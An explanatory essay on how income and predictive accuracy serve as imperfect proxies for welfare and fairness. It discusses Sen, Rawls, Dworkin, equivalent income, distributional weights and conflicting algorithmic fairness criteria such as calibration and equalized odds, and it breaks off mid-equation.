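# Income and accuracy as proxies: how measures of welfare and fairness diverge from what people value

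## What income and accuracy are meant to measure

Economists and governments use income to measure how well off people are. Computer scientists use accuracy, the share of a model's predictions that are correct, to judge whether an algorithm works, and they compare accuracy between groups of people to judge whether it is fair. Both numbers are easy to obtain and for outsiders to check, and both are proxies. A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about because they believe the two go together. Much of the argument over income and accuracy is about how far that belief holds.

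Suppose two people earn the same salary, but one has a disability and has to spend much of that salary on a wheelchair, taxis where the buses have no ramp, and a paid helper in the mornings. Measured by income, they are equally well off. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) uses a case of this kind to argue that people with equal resources can still lead unequal lives.

Suppose a bank decides on loans with the help of a model, a program that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new applicants. The model is right about 80 percent of the applicants in each of two groups. The groups are equal when measured by accuracy, even though most of the mistakes in one group are turning away people who would have repaid, and most in the other are lending to people who cannot repay.

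### Means and ends

Someone asked why a pay rise is good might say that it pays for a bigger flat, which is good because the children will sleep better, and so on. A similar chain of questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) ends at something good in its own right, from which everything earlier in the chain gets its goodness. That final thing is an end, or ultimate good, and has final value. The things before it are means. People value them for what they lead to, so their value is instrumental.

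Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* that wealth is "merely useful and for the sake of something else". Lundgard suspects the same is true of accuracy. People who deal with an algorithm may well want it to be accurate, but they ultimately value other things too.

Something can be both a means and an end. In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon sorts goods into three kinds: harmless pleasures, which people welcome for their own sake; knowledge, sight and health, which they want both for themselves and for their results; and tiresome things like money-making, which they choose only for the reward. Aristotle says people would choose honour, pleasure and reason even if nothing came of them, but also choose them for the sake of happiness. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates the question of whether something is an end or a means from the question of whether its goodness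 comes from its own properties or from its relations to other things. For example, people can prize a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake, but do so partly because of the role it plays in their lives.

Income and accuracy could be mixed goods in this way. Some people value their salary as a sign of status. Someone whom a bank wrongly classifies as likely to default may resent the mistake even if another bank lends them the money the next day.

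Even something valued only as a means can serve as a measure of an end if the two rise and fall together for everyone being compared. A critic must therefore show not only that a measure counts a means, but also that the means and the end diverge. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer differs from one means to another.

Lundgard uses "means" and "proxy" almost interchangeably when writing about accuracy, but a means helps bring about an end, while a proxy only has to correlate with it, as a thermometer reading correlates with a fever without causing it. Income is usually both a means to welfare and a proxy for it, so giving people money may help them even where income is a poor guide to who is worst off.

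### Measure and rule

Theories of distributive justice are about who should get what. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Lundgard divides any principle of distribution into a measure and a rule. The measure is the thing to count, such as income or welfare (how well a life goes for the person who lives it). The rule is how to distribute it, for instance equally or to the worst off first. "Equal income" and "equal predictive accuracy" have the same rule, equality, but different measures, income and accuracy. Researchers on fair machine learning tend to treat the measure and the rule as one thing, a "fairness metric", and Lundgard objects that people can then argue hard about one while taking the other for granted.

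A better rule for distributing opportunities does not correct a bad measure of how much people benefit from them. Lundgard imagines a hiring platform that sends timed online tests to promising applicants, and deliberately sends more of them to members of groups that employers have long excluded. But if the tests do not work with screen readers (software that reads a website aloud or turns it into braille), blind applicants gain little from receiving more of them.

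The rule could be applied to the salary case by giving the disabled person more income, but Lundgard answers that the extra may fall short of what the accommodations cost, and that money doesn't help where an employer refuses to alter the workplace. A simpler difficulty is that whoever decides how much extra to give has to know how much worse off the disabled person is, and because an income figure doesn't contain that information, they are already using a second measure.

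### Predictions and two kinds of error

Engineers train a model on past cases with a recorded outcome, called the label, which here is "repaid" or "defaulted". The model then predicts the label for a particular person, and accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. A wrong prediction is either a false positive, where the model predicts an event that does not happen, or a false negative, where the model predicts no event but one happens.

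Suppose the bank once lent to everyone who applied, 100 people from each group, and now checks its model's predictions of default against who defaulted. The figures are invented.

| Prediction and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default, defaulted (correct) | 4 | 16 |
| Predicted default, repaid (false positive) | 4 | 16 |
| Predicted repayment, defaulted (false negative) | 16 | 4 |
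| Predicted repayment, repaid (correct) | 76 | 64 |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |

In each group 80 people repaid. The model would have refused 4 of them in group A and 16 in group B, so a reliable borrower in group B is four times as likely to be wrongly refused. The model therefore looks fair if fairness means equal accuracy, but unfair if it means equal false positive rates. Accuracy of 80 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that predicted repayment for all 200 applicants would be equally accurate in both groups without distinguishing between applicants at all.

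Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss a dispute over COMPAS, a score used in the American justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Equal error rates are only one way to define equal treatment. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lists several others and notes that some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time except in rare circumstances.

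The bank's model gives group A 92 loans and group B 68, but this doesn't show that group A benefits more. Of group A's loans, 16 go to people who will default, and some of them may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Binns points out that researchers generally assume outcomes such as loans are means, or barriers, to something more valuable. A table of errors doesn't measure that more valuable thing, so someone would have to follow up with the borrowers to find out how they fared.

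### The social welfare function

Economists combine measure and rule in a single formula, the social welfare function, which ranks states of society from the situations of all the individuals in them:

W = F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Each u is one person's situation on the chosen measure, n is the number of people, and F is the rule that turns the list into one number, W. A higher W means a better state.

Sen (1979) posed the modern debate's question in the lecture *Equality of What?*, which discusses versions in which each u is a person's utility, the economist's term for welfare expressed as a number. For a utilitarian, F is the sum. Another possible F counts only the utility of the worst-off person. People often credit that second version to the philosopher John Rawls, but Sen points out that although Rawls puts the worst off first, he counts "primary goods", a broad list of resources that includes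 income, rights and opportunities, rather than utility.

Changing F can change who gets more income. In one of Sen's examples, a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. To illustrate with numbers, suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, the disabled person's utility is the square root of their income, and the other person's is twice the square root of theirs. The sum of utilities is highest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80. The utility of the worse-off person is highest when the disabled person gets 80 and the other gets 20. Both calculations use the same measure and differ only in F. Under the sum, as Sen observes, the disabled person loses twice, getting less utility from each level of income and then less income too. Sen adds that this need not always happen. It depends on the disabled person also gaining less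 from an extra unit of income, and sometimes they would gain more.

### Construct validity and how proxies fail

Nobody can directly observe a person's socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Social scientists call such things constructs and infer them from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach, who brought this idea from the social sciences into the debate on algorithmic fairness, stress that validity is always a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics.

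Validity differs from reliability, which means getting the same answer twice. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) likens poor reliability to statistical variance and poor validity to statistical bias. Bathroom scales that add two kilos every morning are reliable but not valid. Jacobs and Wallach retell a case of poor reliability, in which a formula based on pupils' test scores rated Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

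Accuracy only compares predictions with labels, so high accuracy is no evidence of construct validity if the label measures the wrong thing. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used a label that covered any claim containing an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. A model could predict this label very well and still be poor at finding fraud, and further testing against the same label would not reveal the problem.

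Coston proposes a partial check that tests whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it should not, such as an applicant's race. When applied to an admissions model, the check showed this for gender but not for race. Failing the check does not prove the model invalid, because the test can miss real validity, but it gives the developers reason to reconsider what they are predicting.

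A proxy can fail in three ways. It can omit part of the good it stands for, relate to that good differently for different people, or change when people act on the proxy.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate omission with an artist who has a large fortune but a small income. Judging the artist's social position by income would place it too low. The label behind COMPAS, which defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, similarly omits crimes that never lead to an arrest. It also includes arrests of innocent people.

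Income does count all of the disabled earner's pay, but that pay does less for them than it would for someone without a disability. A review of Sen's work in the London Review of Books makes the general point that the same extra resource does not bring the same gain to different people, or even to one person in different circumstances. Algorithms can go wrong in the same way. Some American health programmes offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and identify them with models that predict the cost of their care. Black patients have had less access to care, so less has been spent on them than on other patients with the same needs, and a model that predicts cost will underestimate how ill they are.

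Test scores are the standard example of a proxy that changes when people use it. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts began to base teachers' jobs on score-based ratings, schools manipulated the figures and teachers taught to the test. More generally, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, which is known as Goodhart's law.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Adding wealth to income solves the problem in the artist's case but does little for the disabled earner, whose problem is what each pound can buy. Adding more tests may only lead teachers to coach pupils for those tests too.

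### The rival measures

Sen's question, "equality of what?", has drawn several answers from philosophers, and machine learning has added one of its own.

- Resourcists, Rawls among them, would measure the things people can possess or use, such as income, wealth, rights and opportunities.
- Many researchers on algorithmic fairness would look at how accurate a model's predictions are for each group of people.
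- Welfarists would measure how well people's lives go for them, whether they understand that as pleasure or as the satisfaction of preferences.
- Capability theorists, including Sen and Martha Nussbaum, would measure what people are really free to do and be, because people differ in what they can make of the same resources.

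## The case for measuring advantage by income and resources

Resourcists think a government should compare its citizens by what they have rather than by how happy they are. Their main argument is that money, rights and opportunities are useful for almost any aim, so people who disagree about which aims are worth having can still agree on who has more means to pursue them. Resourcists can therefore accept Aristotle's view that people want wealth only for the sake of something else.

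### National income and Kuznets's warning

When the Great Depression began, the US government had no up-to-date estimate of the size of the economy and could only guess how far it had shrunk. In 1932 the Senate asked the Department of Commerce for one. Senator Robert La Follette, who proposed the request, wanted more federal spending and needed to know where it should go, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets led the work and was responsible for the text of the department's report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

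Kuznets defined national income as the market value of everything the country produced, minus the materials and equipment used up in producing it. Kane (2012), in *Measures and Motivations*, reports that national income fell by more than half during the Depression, and by over 70 percent in construction, mining and manufacturing. After adjusting for falling prices, the drop between 1929 and 1932 was about 30 percent, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part 2*.

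The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes Kuznets's warning to the Senate that a country's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its national income. His estimate left out unpaid work in the home and valued everything at market prices, which depend partly on who has money to spend. Kuznets also cautioned, in passages reprinted in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, that an exact number can make a complicated thing look simple, and that a country with twice the income of another is not necessarily twice "as well off".

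Kuznets was also troubled by some of what the figure included. People who move to a city for work have to pay for the commute, and he thought an ideal measure would treat such "regrettable necessities" as costs of production rather than benefits. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes a 1937 passage in which he wanted to subtract all spending on armaments.

According to Kane, Kuznets thought national income was an imperfect guide to economic welfare. But he did not conclude that the government should measure welfare directly, because he thought nobody could measure people's actual welfare and the data for it would never exist.

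During the Second World War, Commerce Department economists under Milton Gilbert developed gross national product (GNP), which counted everything the government bought, including tanks and bombs, as national output. Other analysts had subtracted the $56 billion of defence spending planned for 1943 from national income and concluded that civilians would have to give up a great deal. Gilbert's tables, which broke spending down by type, suggested that only about 10 percent of the war output would come at the expense of everyday consumer goods, services and civilian government. About 48 percent would come from cutting investment and durable goods such as cars, and the rest from more people working, longer hours and higher productivity. After the war, GNP became the figure officials used to steer the economy, and governments still watch a closely related measure, gross domestic product (GDP),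 more than any other number.

Kuznets complained that under Gilbert's method any rise in government spending raised measured output, whether or not anyone benefited. Gilbert defended the method on the grounds that statisticians did not have to decide which purchases were beneficial or necessary. Kuznets thought they could not avoid such decisions if the total was to measure more than the volume of transactions. He had a point, since the method treats a bomb and a lorryload of bread as equally good if they cost the same. But people who disagree about the value of bombs can all apply the method and get the same answer. Philosophers who defend resources as a measure of justice make a similar argument about individuals.

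### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book from 1971, proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which he defined as things a rational person wants whatever else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls them "all-purpose means". They go well beyond income. Rawls's later list, which *Primary goods, social* (2015) reproduces, has five parts:

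- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and of association
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of a society that let people feel they count as much as anyone else

Rawls knew that people use these goods to get something further, and he considered the objection that a theory of justice should measure the resulting satisfaction. He rejected this partly because people have different ideas of a good life. As *The Theory of Justice as Fairness* explains, some people put happiness above everything, while others would rather live with integrity even if it makes them less happy. A government that measured everyone's happiness would side with the first group. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls argued against economists' assumption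 that all rational people pursue a single common good. He thought citizens could agree on the means they all need even though they would never agree on the ends.

Rawls also treats people as responsible for their aims. He assumes that they can adjust those aims to the share they can fairly expect, so someone with expensive tastes has no claim to a larger income than someone who is content with less. Measuring advantage by satisfaction would take that responsibility away, because people who needed more to be satisfied would seem worse off.

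Another reason to measure advantage by resources is that Rawls is judging institutions, such as laws and tax systems, which can distribute rights, opportunities and income but not happiness. He compares a just society to a series of fair bets. If the bets are fair and everyone entered them freely, the result is fair however the money ends up, and nobody has to ask which gambler needed it most. Similarly, he thinks that once the institutions are just, officials no longer have to track everyone's changing circumstances.

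The comparison only works if the institutions were fair to begin with, and checking that requires combining five kinds of goods into one index. Rawls simplifies this task. Under his theory, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, so only authority, income and wealth vary. The difference principle allows inequalities in these only if they improve the position of the worst off, so applying it requires identifying the worst-off group but not measuring how far it is below the others. The goods then need exact weights only for that group, and Rawls would set them by asking which combination it would be rational for a typical member to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuition.

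Rawls adds that people who have more of one of these goods frequently have more of the others. This is probably the best defence of using income alone, since income could then stand in for the whole index. But the index itself measures only means, and income can be a poor proxy even for that. For example, a foreign worker may earn a high salary but be badly off in primary goods because they cannot vote or change employers.

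### A standard that anyone can check

Rawls's remaining reason is that primary goods seem the most practical basis for a measure everyone can recognise and accept. Lundgard calls this demand the publicity criterion. Anyone should be able to understand the measure and check the information behind it, because citizens cannot hold a government to account for an injustice they cannot verify.

Resourcists and their critics agree that a measure of advantage should be public, but they disagree about whether a public measure can also be sensitive, meaning that it responds to differences between people and their circumstances. Resourcists say it cannot, for two reasons that Lundgard sets out. A sensitive measure needs a great deal of information, some of which people would rather keep private. And if the measure varies with each person's circumstances, it is unclear how to compare people whose circumstances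 differ. Lundgard likens a public standard to the metric system, which lets scientists in different places compare and verify each other's results.

A benefits office can check an applicant's income against a payslip. To find out how well the applicant's life is going, officials would have to ask about health, marriage and state of mind, and decide how much each answer should count. Two officials might well decide differently, and the applicant would struggle to prove either wrong.

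Publicity alone doesn't justify a measure of advantage, since height is very easy to check but nobody would use it to decide who is worst off. Resourcists also need their claim that resources are useful for whatever people want to do. Sen disputes this claim, objecting that people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

### Dworkin's auction and insurance market

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to make resources more sensitive to people's preferences without measuring welfare. He imagined people arriving on a desert island and dividing up what they find. Identical shares would be unfair, because someone who hates fishing would get the same stretch of beach as someone who loves it. So everyone gets equal buying power and bids for what they want in an auction. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* says the auction continues until nobody wants to run it again, and that the result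 should pass what Dworkin calls the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own.

An auction also gives a reason to care about prices. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, Dworkin says that the resources devoted to one person's life should be measured by how important they are to other people. If one person gets the only vineyard on the island, the others go without it, and the price reflects how much they wanted it.

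After the auction some islanders will work harder or save more, and Dworkin thinks they should be allowed to keep what they gain. But he does not want people's shares to depend on how talented or healthy they happen to be. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes his view that the distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive".

The auction cannot achieve this alone, because someone born blind would still envy a sighted person's earning power. According to Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), Dworkin's solution is to ask how much insurance the average person would buy against a condition if nobody knew whether they had it. The state then collects the premiums as taxes and pays out to the people who have it.

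Income figures alone don't settle how much extra a disabled person should get, but Dworkin could set the amount by what people would choose to insure for. Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disability, and the average person would buy insurance that pays £20,000 a year if they had it. A premium of £200 a year from everyone would cover the payments. This method doesn't require estimating anyone's happiness.

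Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* argues that the insurance payout would probably not satisfy the envy test, since someone who cannot work might receive a generous sum and still prefer the position of someone who can. Dworkin could reply that no sum would remove all envy and that his scheme comes as close as possible. But the insurance an average person would choose may be a poor guide to what a particular disabled person needs. Dworkin's scheme is also harder for the public to verify, because nobody can look up what people would have bought in a hypothetical market.

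### Turning preferences into money

Economists have a more general way of taking people's preferences into account. They ask how much money would matter as much to people as some other change in their lives. Suppose someone who earns £30,000 a year has a chronic illness that a new treatment would cure, and they would give up at most £9,900 a year to be cured. This is the compensating variation, the amount that, if taken away after the change, would leave them as well off as before. If they stayed ill, they would need an extra £14,800 a year to be as well off as the cure would make them. This is the equivalent variation.

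The two amounts differ because the person starts from a different position in each case. They can pay no more than their income of £30,000, but there is no such limit on what they might ask for. If the change were a loss, such as the closure of a clinic, the compensating variation would be the payment that made up for it, and the equivalent variation would be what the person would pay to prevent it.

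Money-metric utility applies the same idea to a person's whole situation. It is the least someone would need to spend, at a fixed set of prices, to be as satisfied as they are now. For example, someone who spends £2,000 a month in London might need only £1,500 at Leeds prices to be just as satisfied, so £1,500 is their money-metric utility at those prices. An ordinary price index would compare the cost of one fixed basket of goods in both cities. Money-metric utility also accounts for how people change what they buy when prices change, for example by renting a bigger flat and eating out less.

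Economists using this method need to know only what each person would choose, not how one person's feelings compare with another's, and they can express the answer in pounds. The disadvantage is that richer people can offer more. If someone on £300,000 had the same illness and preferences, and would give up the same share of their income to be cured, they would pay about £99,000. An economist who added up what people would pay would count that cure as ten times as valuable as the one for the person on £30,000.

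### What an extra pound is worth

Most economists accept that an extra pound benefits a poor person more than a rich one. This is called diminishing marginal utility, and it is why some official indices use the logarithm of income. If utility is the logarithm of income y, an extra pound adds about 1/y, so it is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

An economist can use this to give each person's gains and losses a distributional weight. If a pound has a weight of 1 for someone on £30,000, its weight for someone on an income of y is

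weight = (30,000 / y)^η

where η, the elasticity of marginal utility, says how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. Logarithmic utility means η = 1. A higher η favours poorer people more strongly.

| Income | Weight if η = 1 | Weight if η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 10 | 25 |
| £15,000 | 2 | 2.6 |
| £30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| £60,000 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| £300,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Suppose a regulation imposes a cost of £100 on someone with an income of £30,000 and saves £20 for someone with an income of £3,000. Without weights, it produces a net loss of £80. With η = 1, the £20 counts as £200, so the regulation produces a net gain of £100. Weights also deal with the problem of the two cures. With η = 1, the £99,000 that the richer patient would pay has a weight of one tenth, so it counts the same as the poorer patient's £9,900.

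The US government briefly encouraged agencies to use such weights. Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) describes a November 2023 revision that suggested distributional weights with η = 1.4. Agencies could choose whether to use them, but still had to present traditional estimates, which count everyone's dollar the same. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. That April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) rescinded the revision of a companion circular on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version.

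Defenders of unweighted estimates often argue that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people than regulations are. They can also object that weighted results depend heavily on η. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 raises the weight of someone with a tenth of the reference income from 10 to 25, which could change the verdict on many regulations, and few members of the public could say which value of η is right. But treating every dollar alike is also a choice of weights, because it sets η at zero and so assumes that an extra dollar does as much for a millionaire as for someone who can't pay the rent.

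### Equivalent income

Distributional weights still treat two people with the same income alike, even if one of them is seriously ill. Equivalent income accounts for the illness by asking what income, combined with good health and other reference conditions, a person would find as good as their actual life. *On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey 2026) gives a general formula that can include employment and family status as well as health. The calculation is short when it includes only income and health.

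Let y be a person's income and h their health, on a scale where 1 is full health. Suppose their preferences fit the formula ln(y) + r × h, where r is the weight of health relative to the logarithm of income. If r is 2, an improvement of 0.1 in health is worth as much to them as a 22 percent rise in income. Now let h\* be the reference level of health. Equivalent income, E, is the income that would make life at h\* exactly as good as their actual life:

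ln(E) + r × h\* = ln(y) + r × h

Solving for E gives

E = y × exp(r(h − h\*))

Equivalent income is a person's actual income minus what they would pay to reach the reference conditions. If the reference is full health (h\* = 1), a person with a chronic illness, an income of £30,000, health of 0.8 and r = 2 has an equivalent income of 30,000 × exp(−0.4), or about £20,100. They would therefore pay about £9,900 for a cure. A healthy person on £24,000 has an equivalent income of £24,000, so they are better off despite earning £6,000 less.

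Fleurbaey considers it a great advantage that the formula needs only relative weights. Economists have to find out how people trade health against income, but not how happy either makes them. They can estimate r from people's preferences, and it can differ between people. If the ill person cared less about health and had an r of 0.5, their equivalent income would be about £27,100, which would make them better off than the healthy person on £24,000. Two people in identical circumstances can thus be unequally well off because they want different things, which allows for the disagreement about the good life that Rawls began from.

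The main objection is that someone has to choose the reference values, and the choice can seem arbitrary. It can reverse the ranking when people's preferences differ, but not when everyone has the same r, because changing h\* then multiplies every equivalent income by the same factor. For example, the choice could determine whether Joan, who is ill but not very concerned about her health, ranks above Peter, who is healthy and values his health highly.

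| | Income | Health | r | Equivalent income if h\* = 1 | Equivalent income if h\* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | £30,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | £27,100 | £30,000 |
| Peter | £24,000 | 1 | 2 | £24,000 | £35,800 |

Joan is better off if the reference is full health, and Peter is better off if it is Joan's level of health.

Fleurbaey replies that the reference values should be "good" or "normal" ones, so that equivalent income is actual income corrected for whatever a person lacks. This is a good choice because, when the reference is full health, every healthy person's equivalent income equals their actual income, however much they value their health. With a reference of 0.8, Peter would count as richer than an equally healthy neighbour on the same salary who cared less about health.

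The reply is convincing for health, since nearly everyone would rather be well than ill. It is weaker for family status, another dimension Fleurbaey mentions, because people disagree about whether it is better to be married with children or single without them. Equivalent income also lacks some of the simplicity that made income attractive. A government can publish the formula, but checking someone's equivalent income requires their payslip, their medical history and an estimate of their preferences.

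Even a government that adopted equivalent income would not necessarily give more to people who are ill. If utility is ln(y) + r × h, an extra pound adds 1/30,000 to the utility of the ill person in the first example and 1/24,000 to that of the healthy person. Weights based only on diminishing marginal utility would therefore favour the healthy person, who is already better off. Fleurbaey points out that the 2023 Circular A-4 and the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising policies, both use only weights of this kind. To put the ill person first, a government would also need a rule giving priority to whoever has the lowest equivalent income.

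## The case for judging fairness by accuracy

Resourcists defend income by saying that money is useful for almost any aim, and defenders of accuracy can say much the same about accurate predictions. A bank may want profit while a charity wants to lend to poor families, but both need to know how likely each applicant is to repay. People who disagree about who should get a loan can therefore still agree that the predictions should be as accurate as possible.

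Some defenders of accuracy leave fairness to whoever uses the predictions. Others think a fair decision-maker applies one cutoff to reliable estimates of risk. Still others treat accuracy as a benefit in its own right, which an algorithm should provide to every group.

### Accuracy serves every aim

A lender with a better estimate of risk can do at least as well as before, whatever its goal, because it can ignore the extra information. This argument supports informative probabilities rather than a high percentage of correct predictions, which a model can achieve by predicting repayment for everyone when most borrowers repay.

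*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) divides an algorithmic decision system into two parts. In bank lending, a predictive model uses what the bank knows about an applicant to estimate the probability of default. A decision function then combines that probability with a score for how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and determines whether to lend. Beigang thinks calling a decision accurate is a category mistake, as is talking about the expected utility of a prediction.

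Suppose the model gives an applicant a 10 percent chance of default. A bank that earns £500 from a repaid loan and loses £5,000 on a default would lose £50 on average by lending to her, so it refuses. A charity with the same earnings and losses might add £200 for the good the loan does her if she repays. It would then value the loan at £130 on average, so it lends. The two lenders value the loan differently, but neither would gain from a less accurate prediction.

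On this view, lending can be unfair in two ways. The predictions can contain systematic errors about one group, or the decisions can distribute loans unjustly even though the predictions are sound. Beigang argues that the two problems need different solutions, and that researchers have run into paradoxes by looking for one formula to cover both.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, work out what the decision should look like when places are limited. They imagine a planner who chooses people for a job or a course and gives each group a welfare weight, ψ, which is higher for a disadvantaged group. If p is a person's predicted outcome, the planner ranks everyone by ψ × p and admits people from the top until the places run out. If the last person admitted has a weighted score of c, the rule is to admit anyone for whom

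p ≥ c / ψ

For example, suppose a course admits people according to their chance of completing it, and c is 0.6. Applicants from a group with a weight of 1 need a 60 percent chance, while those from a group with a weight of 1.25 need only 48 percent. A planner who cares more about the disadvantaged group lowers that group's threshold but does not change the predictions.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, had reached the same conclusion using data on college admissions, where including race in the model could make admissions both more equitable and more efficient. Gans (2025), in a paper also called *Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that this happens because a more accurate model is better at finding strong candidates in a disadvantaged group whom an employer or college might otherwise overlook.

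Gans also divides the gap between two groups' average predictions into real differences in the outcome, errors in how people recorded it, and errors in the model's estimates. Better data and modelling can reduce only the errors, and Gans would deal with the real differences through the thresholds.

Rambachan and colleagues even recommend using biased data. If managers give women worse reviews than they deserve, an employer can still train a model to predict reviews and then adjust the results, provided the reviews are somewhat related to how well people work. But to know how much to adjust, the employer needs to know roughly how biased the managers were. The reviews alone don't show this, and it may be what people are disputing.

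Accurate predictions can also serve bad aims. An employer who wants to avoid hiring Black applicants can use extra information to find respectable-looking reasons for rejecting them. Rambachan and colleagues propose requiring employers to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. In their model, a regulator who can see all three can eliminate discrimination by making prejudiced and unprejudiced employers hire in the same way. The model assumes that everyone agrees which outcome to predict, and that applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, regardless of group.

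### Calibrated risk and a single threshold

If every group has the same weight, everyone faces the same threshold, which is set by comparing costs with benefits. For example, if a medical test costs a patient one unit of time and money, and finding the disease early is worth b units, the test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1/b.

Treating people according to a score is fair only if a given score means the same thing for everyone. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of people with a score of 30 percent turn out to have the outcome. It is calibrated within groups if that is true of each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why calibration within groups matters in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 30 percent meant a 20 percent risk for men and a 40 percent risk for women, a doctor would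 have a reason to treat men and women differently even when they had the same score.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* what can happen without calibration. They used American survey data on 18,000 adults to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes, and assumed that patients typically benefit from screening when their risk is above 1.5 percent. That threshold implies that the benefit of finding a case is about 67 times the burden of a test. One model used only age and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and another also used race and ethnicity.

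The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For instance, it gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15 percent, too low for screening, when the true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2 percent. Nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would have been screened when the expected benefit was too small to justify it.

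The same data can be used to test two popular definitions of fairness. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires a decision-maker to select the same share of each group. The model that included race put 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients above the 1.5 percent threshold. Screening 85 percent of each group would mean raising the threshold to about 2.5 percent for Asian patients and lowering it to about 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some white patients would be screened needlessly.

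Equal error rates, or "equalized odds", require each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. At the 1.5 percent threshold, screening would miss 1.7 percent of white patients who have diabetes but less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients who do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7 percent. Here too, the change would harm people in both groups.

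Diabetes screening is a favourable case for a single threshold, because the health system can afford to test everyone who would benefit, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulate a city with a limited budget for free rides to court. Rides cost more for Black residents, who live further away on average. The most efficient allocation gets 730 more people to court and gives about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides gets 710 more people to court instead of 730. The researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, and only 19 percent chose the most efficient option.

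Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that using race, even where it improves predictions, could encourage people to believe in inherent differences between races, and that some people think it wrong in itself. They want anyone who leaves race out to be open about the harm to patients. Calibration, like accuracy, is also measured against the label, so it can mislead when the label is flawed.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

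The dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, was partly about which definition of fairness to use. Angwin and colleagues objected that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in these data reoffended, the score could not satisfy both definitions of fairness.

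The invented figures below show why. A score rates each defendant's risk as either 70 or 20 percent and is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Score of 70% | 60, of whom 42 reoffend | 20, of whom 14 reoffend |
| Score of 20% | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
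| False negative rate | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

If a court treats a score of 70 percent as high risk, people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. Demographic parity also fails, because 60 percent of group A is rated high risk, compared with only 20 percent of group B.

Chouldechova connects these quantities in one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

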